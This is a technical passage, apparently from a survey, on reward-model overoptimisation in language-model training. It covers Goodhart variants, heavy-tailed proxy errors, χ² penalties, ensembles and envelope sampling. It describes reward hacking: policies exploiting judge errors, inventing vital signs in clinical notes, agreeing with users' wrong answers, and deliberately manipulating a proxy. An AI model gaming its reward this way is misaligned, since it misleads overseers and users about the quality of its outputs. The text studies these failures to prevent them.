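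The loss generally does not grow exponentially with the residual ρ or with 1/β, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that it does. The factor exp(ρ/β) grows exponentially, but the formula for the loss divides by that factor's average. With gold rewards between −1 and 1, the loss cannot exceed 2. Doubling C's proxy score to 6 at β = 0.5 raises the loss only from 1.30 to 1.74, almost the maximum possible at that β. For large β, the loss is roughly −Cov_ref(r*, ρ)/β, so it grows only linearly with 1/β. This approximation gives 0.020 at β = 5, where the exact loss is 0.024.

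A larger residual need not do more harm. Adding 100 to every proxy score makes all the residuals very large but leaves the policy unchanged. The loss can even vanish as β shrinks. If the proxy gave C a score of 0.9, it would still wrongly rank C above A, and it would rank 94% of pairs correctly, barely more than before. But B would now have the highest score under both rewards, so both tilted policies would converge on B. The loss would peak at about 0.09 and fall to 0.02 by β = 0.05. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that for finite sets of responses and small β, a policy tilted towards one reward falls short of the best possible score on another unless the two rewards share the same top response.

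Suppose the residual is pure noise, meaning that it is independent of r* under the reference policy, and exp(ρ/β) has a finite mean. The covariance in the second formula is then zero, so optimising the proxy gives the same mean gold reward as optimising r* with the same β. However, the policy moves further from the reference, because it also shifts towards responses that the proxy overrates by chance. If the gold reward and the residual are both normal with equal variances, the KL divergence doubles. In that case, optimising the proxy at a fixed KL divergence gives about 71% of the gain in gold reward that optimising r* would give.

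Gans also considers a reward that mixes true quality with a spurious feature, such as a confident tone. Optimisation then weights each level of quality by an extra factor, which depends on how much of the feature the responses at that level have. This factor can dominate as β shrinks, and the feature does harm if worse responses have more of it.

For bounded rewards, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss. The bound is a constant times the standard deviation of the gold reward times the root-mean-square residual, with both computed under the reference policy. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.48 and the root-mean-square residual is 0.57. The constant can be as large as exp(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest absolute reward. At β = 0.5, the bound for the example is about 89,000, or 1,600 if we first subtract 1 from all the rewards. The bound guarantees a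 small loss when the proxy is sufficiently accurate, but it is almost uninformative for a proxy with a rare large error.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on proxy errors. They present their formula as an explanation of a curve that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, in the first systematic study of overoptimisation in language models.

That study used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as its synthetic gold reward. The initial policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses. The researchers set aside 10% of these pairs for testing and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the proxy and gold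 scores. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and two positive coefficients, a and b, that depend on the proxy.

| Method | Gold score | Position of peak (d) | Height of peak |
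|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d(a − b·d) | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·log d) | exp(a/b − 1) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The best-of-N slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). The reinforcement learning slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1. The value a/(2b) is the position of the best-of-N peak, not its height, although a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.

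Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or N ≈ 1,400. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Halving b would double the peak score but move the peak to 25 nats, which would require an impractically large N. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak, whatever the coefficients.

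The evidence is stronger for the best-of-N curve than for the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. They did not test the reinforcement learning curve in this way. If the gold scores are sub-Gaussian, that curve also cannot be right for small d, because its slope becomes infinite at zero, while the square-root bound derived earlier limits the gain to at most a constant multiple of d. Gao and colleagues knew about the infinite slope, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

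Larger proxies were more robust. As the number of parameters grew, b fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, every proxy could be fitted with the same value of a, and only b varied. More training comparisons also helped, as long as they were new, though the trend was less regular. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the gold score no better than one pass, while 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on the test comparisons were equally robust, whatever their size and training data.

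The researchers compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. One explanation they suggest, based on the Bayesian view of the penalised objective, is that a larger policy simply provides a better prior. They tested only two sizes, so the result may not extend to much more capable models.

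Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N both to raise the gold score and to lower it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised, since a policy can also drift in ways that affect neither reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

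### Kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using four versions of it that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and optimisation selects for both. If quality X and noise Z are both normal, the expected quality of a response with proxy score s is

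E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above the mean in quality. The gold score still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly, so this kind of noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore associate this noise with the coefficient a, which they interpret as how much of the initial rise in the proxy score is real.

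They attribute the fall in gold reward, and so the coefficient b, mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves outside the range where the proxy was trained. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps. On this reading, b is smaller for larger proxies because they extrapolate better.

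The other two versions play a smaller part in Gao and colleagues' account. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. They expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. They considered their models too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

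The shape of the curve cannot confirm this reading. In the three-response example, the gold reward rises and falls in the same way, even though the reference policy already produces C. The proxy's training data could have included C and the proxy could still have scored it wrongly, because C appeared too rarely or because the labellers were wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases with a broader explanation, which attributes the failure to regions with few responses, where the reward model's training data are poorly representative. One commenter discussing Gao and colleagues' post about their paper held that pure independent noise can be separated out cleanly but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

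### When decline is inevitable

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to determine when the gold reward must fall. They replace each proxy score with its quantile u among responses from the reference policy, and treat the gold reward as a function of u. According to their main theorem, as the number of sampled responses N grows, the mean gold reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

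This is not true for every gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The mean gold reward under best-of-N is then

0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N.

The mean gold reward rises from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45, and climbs again to 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about sign changes to a function that itself varies with N. For best-of-N, the mean gold reward still cannot change direction more often than the gold reward does as u increases. If the gold reward rises and then falls across the proxy's range, the mean therefore has at most one peak.

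Another of their results, about very large N, still holds. As N grows, the selected response's proxy score moves closer to the top of the range. If the gold reward slopes downwards as u approaches 1, the mean gold reward must eventually fall, and if it slopes upwards, the mean must eventually rise. Decline is therefore inevitable only if, among the very highest-scoring responses, a higher proxy score goes with a lower gold reward. This is hard to check from ordinary samples, since 1,000 reference responses include only about one from the top 0.1%.

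Khalaf and colleagues also tie the early behaviour to the slope at the bottom of the range. This doesn't hold for best-of-N, because at N = 1 the responses already come from the whole range. If the gold reward rises over the lowest 5% of proxy scores and falls over the rest, the mean gold reward can fall from the first step.

### Later experiments

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those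 in the dataset.

As β decreased and the models drifted further, the win rate generally rose and then fell. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately. The largest was more robust and showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Runs with a weak constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show whether the reinforcement learning or the best-of-N formula is better.

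A version of DPO that corrected for length also overoptimised, so longer answers do not fully explain the problem. Developers could not have detected it from the usual training measurements either, because for DPO and SLiC the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. A model can fit its comparisons well and still give too much probability to responses outside them, as in the earlier example where labellers never saw C.

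Khalaf and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the synthetic gold reward. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or 25% of the labels corrupted. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The gold reward rose and fell in some runs. They note that when a proxy conflicts with the gold reward throughout, it is best not to optimise at all.

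The more recent study by Aouad and colleagues used a gold model more than ten times the size of the original. They leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

Experiments with a synthetic gold reward cannot measure the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

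In one example from the experiment, the prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model gave it 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and the gold model gave it 0.55. The experiment therefore recorded an improvement where a person would see a correct answer replaced by a wrong one.

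This limitation probably makes the measured losses too small. The proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so it also learns the gold model's mistakes, and optimisation favours responses that benefit from them, which the experiment records as a gain. Suppose the gold model's score is what people want plus independent noise with a third as much variance, and everything is normally distributed. The true gain is then 75% of the recorded one. If the gold model's errors are larger among extreme responses, real quality will also peak earlier than the recorded score. The noiseless labels in the original experiment add to the bias, because human labels would have produced a worse proxy.

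However, the bias could go the other way at high divergence. The gold model was also trained on ordinary responses, so it may give low scores to unusual answers that people would like, which would exaggerate the fall. The results of Rafailov and colleagues make it less likely that this explains the whole decline, because quality also fell when rated by GPT-4, which had not supplied the training labels. But GPT-4 is also only a stand-in for people and could share some of the gold model's mistakes. Only human ratings of responses from policies at several stages of optimisation can settle the size of the bias and, at high divergence, its direction.

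## What the KL penalty and other remedies can repair

The usual defence of the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy where the proxy can be trusted. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The proxy is accurate on responses that are typical of the reference policy.
2. A policy with a low KL divergence from the reference policy mostly produces such responses.
3. Therefore, a low-KL policy earns roughly the gold reward that its proxy score suggests.

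Premise 1 is reasonable when the training comparisons come from the reference policy, but it allows large errors on rare responses, and Premise 2 does not rule those responses out. If the reference policy produces some group of responses once in a thousand attempts, a policy only 1 nat away can produce them up to 22% of the time. For a group produced once in a million attempts, the maximum is still 9.5%.

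The conclusion can therefore fail even when both premises hold. Suppose the proxy overrates those one-in-a-million responses by 10 points and is otherwise perfect. Its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.01, yet it overrates the policy 1 nat away by 0.95 points. The size of this overestimate depends on how large the rare errors can be.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

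The construction raises the total probability of all responses with proxy scores above a high threshold t, while keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. Suppose a response's proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. Responses above the threshold then score 1.5t on average.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, reference policy | Probability above t, new policy | Rise in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
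|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.034 |

The KL divergence is roughly the new probability of the extreme responses times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has grown. If the threshold t rises from a thousand to a million, the policy can produce these responses a thousand times less often for the same gain in proxy reward, while the logarithm only about doubles. With an exponential tail, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and each point of proxy reward would require about 1 nat of divergence at any threshold.

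The gold reward barely changes, while the proxy reward rises by 1,500. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, the square-root bound limits its change to 0.26 points at a KL divergence of 0.034 nats. In this case the average of exp(r̃/β) is infinite for every β, so the tilted policy does not exist and the penalised objective has no maximum.

Light-tailed errors can be harmless if they are independent of the gold reward, because tilting towards the proxy then raises the gold reward as much as tilting towards r* would, as shown earlier. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the gold reward has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as β shrinks. This holds for normal distributions but can fail for exponential tails, which their definition of light-tailed also includes. Suppose the gold reward and the error are exponentially distributed with means of 1 and 2. Tilted policies then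 exist only for β above 2, and as β approaches 2 the mean error grows without limit while the mean gold reward approaches only 2.

Independence matters as much as the tails. In one of their counterexamples, the gold reward is standard normal. The error has a mean of zero at every level of quality, but its variance is 4 for responses with gold rewards between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Strong optimisation then selects mediocre responses with large errors, and the mean gold reward approaches 1 however many better responses exist. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but even among mediocre responses, optimisation favours the best.)

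These results do not depend on the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only responses with proxy scores above a threshold, which resembles best-of-N with a large N. Under slightly stronger assumptions, if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the gold reward, the mean gold reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, because very high proxy scores come mostly from large errors on ordinary responses.

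To see whether real reward models had heavy tails, the team tested two from that period, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 points of proxy reward.

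The tests are reassuring about those models, but they have limits. Samples of this size cannot show how scores behave among responses rarer than about one in 10,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests measured the proxy's scores, not its errors, which nobody can measure without r*. Kwa and colleagues note that the proxy's scores could be light-tailed while both the gold reward and the error are heavy-tailed, though they consider this unlikely.

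One reply to the theorem is that real rewards are bounded, because there are finitely many responses of limited length. Suppose the highest possible score is 10, the average is 0, and the reference policy reaches 10 with probability 10⁻²⁰. Raising the mean by 1 point through those responses alone requires a KL divergence of 4.3 nats, so the policy can't exploit them while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. Developers can enforce a bound by clipping scores, but this may misrepresent the goal. For example, a trading agent could receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

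Another reply is that training may never find these policies. A policy-gradient method reinforces only the responses it samples, and it will not sample one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, but they think the proxy reward and the divergence will more likely grow together.

Overoptimisation can happen in practice without heavy tails. In the three-response example, the rewards are bounded and the gold reward still collapses. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline measured by Gao, Schulman and Hilton comes from errors that depend on quality, since independent light-tailed errors would not produce it.

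### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

For errors of any shape, the relevant measure of drift is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from the policy. Call it C_π. It is an average version of the coverage coefficient discussed earlier, and it equals one plus the χ² divergence. Let ε be the root-mean-square residual under the reference policy, and let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

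E_π|r̃ − r*| = E_ref[ w·|r̃ − r*| ] ≤ √( E_ref[w²] · E_ref[(r̃ − r*)²] ) = √( C_π · ε² ).

Drift can thus magnify the average error by a factor of up to √C_π. In the three-response example, the proxy gives the rare bad response C a score of 3 instead of −1. The policy tilted towards the proxy at β = 0.5 has C_π ≈ 27.9, and ε is 0.57, so the bound is 2.99, compared with an actual average error of 2.98.

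KL divergence controls this factor poorly. The policy at 1 nat that produced one-in-a-million responses 9.5% of the time has a C_π of about 9,000. For this reason, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalising the χ² divergence. If (β/2)·χ² replaces β·KL in the objective, the optimum is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max( 0, (r̃(y) − λ)/β ),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor by which optimisation multiplies a response's probability now grows linearly with its score. If scores vary by at most R, the factor cannot exceed 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty.

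The table shows the optimum for the same flawed proxy.

| β | A | B | C | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.465 | 0.073 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.650 | 0.126 | 0.52 |
| 0.34 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.176 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.560 | 0.440 | 0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |

With the χ² penalty, the mean gold reward peaks at 0.65, more than twice the peak of just under 0.30 with the KL penalty. The policy still collapses onto C if β is too small. The χ² penalty also gives a lower gold reward than the KL penalty when the proxy is right. If C really were worth 3 points, the mean gold reward at β = 0.5 would be 1.03 at the χ² optimum and 2.42 at the KL optimum.

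Researchers call this kind of caution pessimism: the policy treats a high score as less trustworthy when the reference policy rarely produced similar data. No method can avoid the underlying problem completely. A second team led by Audrey Huang, whose work on best-of-N supplied one of the definitions of a gold reward, proved a lower bound. For any algorithm and any coverage level C_π from 16 up to the largest possible, Huang and colleagues show that there is a gold reward, a proxy with error ε, and a competing policy with that coverage or less, such that the algorithm falls short of the competitor by at least

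¼ √( C_π · ε² ).

In a simple version of the argument, a group of responses has reference probability 1/C_π. The true reward of the whole group could be ε√C_π higher or lower than the proxy score, with a root-mean-square error of ε in both cases. An algorithm with access only to the proxy must choose the same policy in both cases, so it loses a substantial part of ε√C_π in at least one of them.

### χPO and pessimistic sampling

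The χPO algorithm from *Correcting the Mythos* applies the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO) by changing one line of code. DPO's implicit reward is β log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). χPO uses

β (z + log z),

and clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. The z term comes from the χ² penalty. The log z term comes from a KL penalty, which the method keeps because the χ² penalty alone can set a probability to exactly zero, and then the reward can't be recovered from the policy.

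Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the shortfall of χPO against any competing policy is at most of order √(C_π/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C_π is the competitor's coverage, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst coverage among the policies it could have chosen. The bound for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the optimum. It also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the gold reward. This factor is about 22,000 for a range of 5 points, so the theorem is more useful as support for the method's design than as a prediction of its performance.

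The example has four responses. A safe one has a reward of ½ and a reference probability of ½. A good one and a bad one have rewards of 1 and 0, and each has a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. The fourth stands for all other responses and has a reward of 0. There is roughly a 14% chance that neither the good nor the bad response appears in the data, and the learned reward may then swap their scores.

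With n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, DPO gives the bad response half the time and falls 0.25 points short of always giving the safe one. At the same β, χPO falls about 0.005 short. Raising β to 0.145 reduces DPO's shortfall to 0.03, which is still several times worse than χPO but hardly supports the paper's conclusion that no β makes DPO work here. The paper also describes a more elaborate construction intended to cover every β.

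The best-of-N team applies the χ² penalty without any training. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, works in three steps:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them with the proxy.
2. Find the λ that makes the average of max(0, (r̃ − λ)/β) over the sample equal to one.
3. Draw responses again and accept each with a probability proportional to that quantity.

In best-of-N, N controls both how much computation the method uses and how hard it optimises, so a large N can lead to overoptimisation. In the new algorithm, β controls how hard it optimises, and a larger N only makes the sampling more exact, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. Actual quality can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

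They tested the pessimistic algorithm on mathematics and science questions with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger reward model, the two methods raised accuracy by 12.1% and 12.0%. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic algorithm, because the team reported its results at the best β but kept N fixed for best-of-N. A developer without the correct answers could not tune β or N.

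All these guarantees assume that ε is small, which we can partly check with expert labels. Suppose experts judge 500 responses from the reference policy and find no errors in the proxy's scores, and that no error can exceed 2 points. We can then be 95% confident that the proxy errs on at most about 0.6% of responses, so ε² is at most 0.024. Keeping C_π below about 10 then limits the average error to 0.5 points. Because errors are bounded, capping the KL divergence at 0.72 nats gives the same limit. With 50,000 labels and no errors, the permitted C_π grows a hundredfold, but the permitted KL divergence grows only to 1.9 nats. The check also assumes that the experts' judgements are gold and that 2 points is the maximum error.

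### The penalty as early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested the KL penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several values of β. At any given KL divergence, the penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised run but the same gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, so its effect resembled stopping the unpenalised run early. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they left it out of their other reinforcement learning experiments.

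This fits the theory, in which the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward at each divergence but not necessarily the highest gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also slows drift from the starting point indirectly, by limiting each update. Gao and colleagues could not explain why these limits seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

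Early stopping is still valuable if the developer stops at the right point. But the developer has to choose both β and the stopping time without seeing r*, unless they pay for some gold labels during training.

The case for the penalty is weaker still in reasoning training, where many recent recipes omit it. An automatic checker for mathematical answers is as accurate on unusual responses as on typical ones, so there is less reason to stay near the reference policy. The penalty also does not help to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that pass the same tests.

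The penalty discourages the large changes that such training is meant to produce. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, any policy that always solves it must have a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats from the reference on that problem. Computing the penalty also requires running the reference model on every training response. The penalty can still help preserve variety among correct answers, but developers who mainly want higher accuracy may not consider that enough reason to use it.

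Two other approaches change how the policy is optimised. Robust optimisation chooses the policy that does best in the worst case over a set of plausible rewards, as in the Wasserstein method of Wang, Liu and Blanchet. Its guarantee holds only if r* is in the set, which nobody can verify from the proxy alone. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients during training, which steers the policy towards regions where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward. It relies on the proxy being closer to r* in such regions. Developers can test this on labelled samples, but only for policies they have already trained.

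### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also try to correct the proxy instead of restraining the policy. They commonly train several reward models and optimise the average score. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent random part. Averaging n models shrinks the random part at a rate of 1/√n but leaves the shared part unchanged. If there are finitely many possible responses, the tilted policy for the average score converges at the same rate to the tilted policy for r* plus the shared error.

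In the three-response example at β = 0.5, C becomes more likely than B if its score exceeds 2.32. Suppose each reward model scores C correctly on average, at −1, but with a random error whose standard deviation is 4. A single model has a 20% chance of scoring C above that threshold. For the average of 16 models, the chance is about 1 in 2,200. But if every model overrates C by 4 points, the average does too, however many models there are.

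Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that an ensemble's policy approaches the gold-optimal policy's performance if the reward models' errors are unbiased. They attribute "herding", a term from Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, to the failure of this assumption. In herding, the members of an ensemble share errors and reward hacking persists. Shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same labels. If labellers prefer a confident tone, for example, every model can learn to overrate it.

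Disagreement between the models in the ensemble indicates roughly how large their independent errors are, but not the errors they share. Detecting shared errors requires judgements from outside the ensemble.

### Relabelling as the policy moves

In iterated RLHF, labellers provide such judgements after each round of optimisation by comparing responses from the latest policy. Developers then retrain the reward model, and training continues. The method benefits because optimisation makes errors common. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, C makes up three-quarters of the new policy's responses, so even a few labels would expose the problem.

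Each round requires another batch of labels and another training run. The method also assumes that labellers can recognise the new policy's mistakes, and planted errors can only partly test this assumption.

Relabelling can also miss cases where the proxy underrates good responses. Optimisation makes those responses rare, so samples from the new policy contain little evidence of the error. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this case to argue for choosing more deliberately which responses to label.

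### Envelope sampling

Their method, envelope sampling, applies when a developer has a cheap judge and can afford a small number of expert labels. The developer chooses a distribution q, has experts label responses drawn from it, uses the labels to correct the judge, and only then optimises the policy. Let r be the corrected reward, π_r the policy tilted towards it, and π* the policy tilted towards r*. The loss on the penalised objective J satisfies

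J(π*) − J(π_r) ≤ (1/(2β)) · G(q) · Var_q(r* − r).

The variance, taken over responses drawn from q, measures how much error remains after the correction. The factor G(q) is the largest ratio π(y)/q(y) over all responses y and all policies π tilted towards a mixture of r and r*. It is large if q rarely produces responses that one of these policies might favour.

Since r* is unknown, the method assumes that both r* and r lie in a set of rewards close to the original judge. For each response, it finds the highest probability that any reward in this set could give it after optimisation. These highest probabilities form the "envelope". Dividing them by their total, T, gives the sampling distribution q*, which makes G(q*) at most T. No other distribution has a smaller worst-case ratio over the whole set. The loss is then at most

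( T/(2β) ) · Var_q*(r* − r).

In practice, the developer can optimise a policy against the uncorrected judge, sample responses from the policy, and accept those with lower probability under the policy more often.

The main theoretical example has K bad responses that the judge overrates, with a combined reference probability of p. Each label corrects only its own response. With K = 100 and p = 0.001, labelling about 1,500 responses sampled from the envelope is enough to correct every bad response with 95% confidence. Labelling even 71,000 sampled from the reference policy would probably leave at least a dozen uncorrected. Assuming that labels don't generalise makes the problem harder than it usually is, since one labelled example of an invented measurement can lead to a rule against all invented measurements.

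In the clinical-note experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rewrote the judge's scoring rules using eight labelled notes. A 4-billion-parameter model then trained against the revised judge for 128 updates. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the synthetic gold reward.

| Model writing the notes | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality under the synthetic gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
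| Trained, judge revised using ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, judge revised using envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the notes were hardly better than before training.

In the other experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8 answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model initially answered 3.1% of the questions wrongly. Tilting it towards the judge at β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. The rate was still 33.5% after 256 labels on ordinary samples, but it was 2.1% with 256 envelope labels.

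In this second, highly controlled test, each question had only two possible answers, and labelling an answer replaced the judge's score with the true one. There were only 116 answers, so a developer could have labelled them all. The experiment shows that the choice of samples matters, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be when a developer cannot list every possible response.

Both experiments also leave open whether the envelope is better than the simpler method of labelling ordinary samples from the policy optimised against the original judge, which is one step of iterated RLHF. On the trivia questions, the simpler method reduced errors to 4.8% with 256 labels. On the clinical notes, it did at least as well as the envelope after 64 updates. With the simpler method, 1 note in 192 had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for samples from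 the original model.

The envelope has a clearer advantage when the judge overrates some bad responses much more than others. Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated a judge that gave four bad responses scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The policy optimised against this judge mostly produced the response scored 8, so labels on its samples did not correct the other three scores, and the loss on J remained above 3.4. After 64 envelope labels, the loss was below 0.2.

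The bound is too loose to be useful for the clinical notes. Quality can vary only between 0 and 1, but at the paper's settings, with the sampler aiming to accept 80% of responses, the bound is at least two billion times the remaining variance. The evidence for the method on language models is therefore experimental.

Dandapanthula and colleagues say that the assumption that r* is close to the judge typically cannot be verified. They choose the size of the set based partly on the typical gap between the judge and the true reward on samples from the judge-optimised policy. Measuring that gap requires gold labels on the responses where the judge is least reliable, and a small sample can still miss the largest errors.
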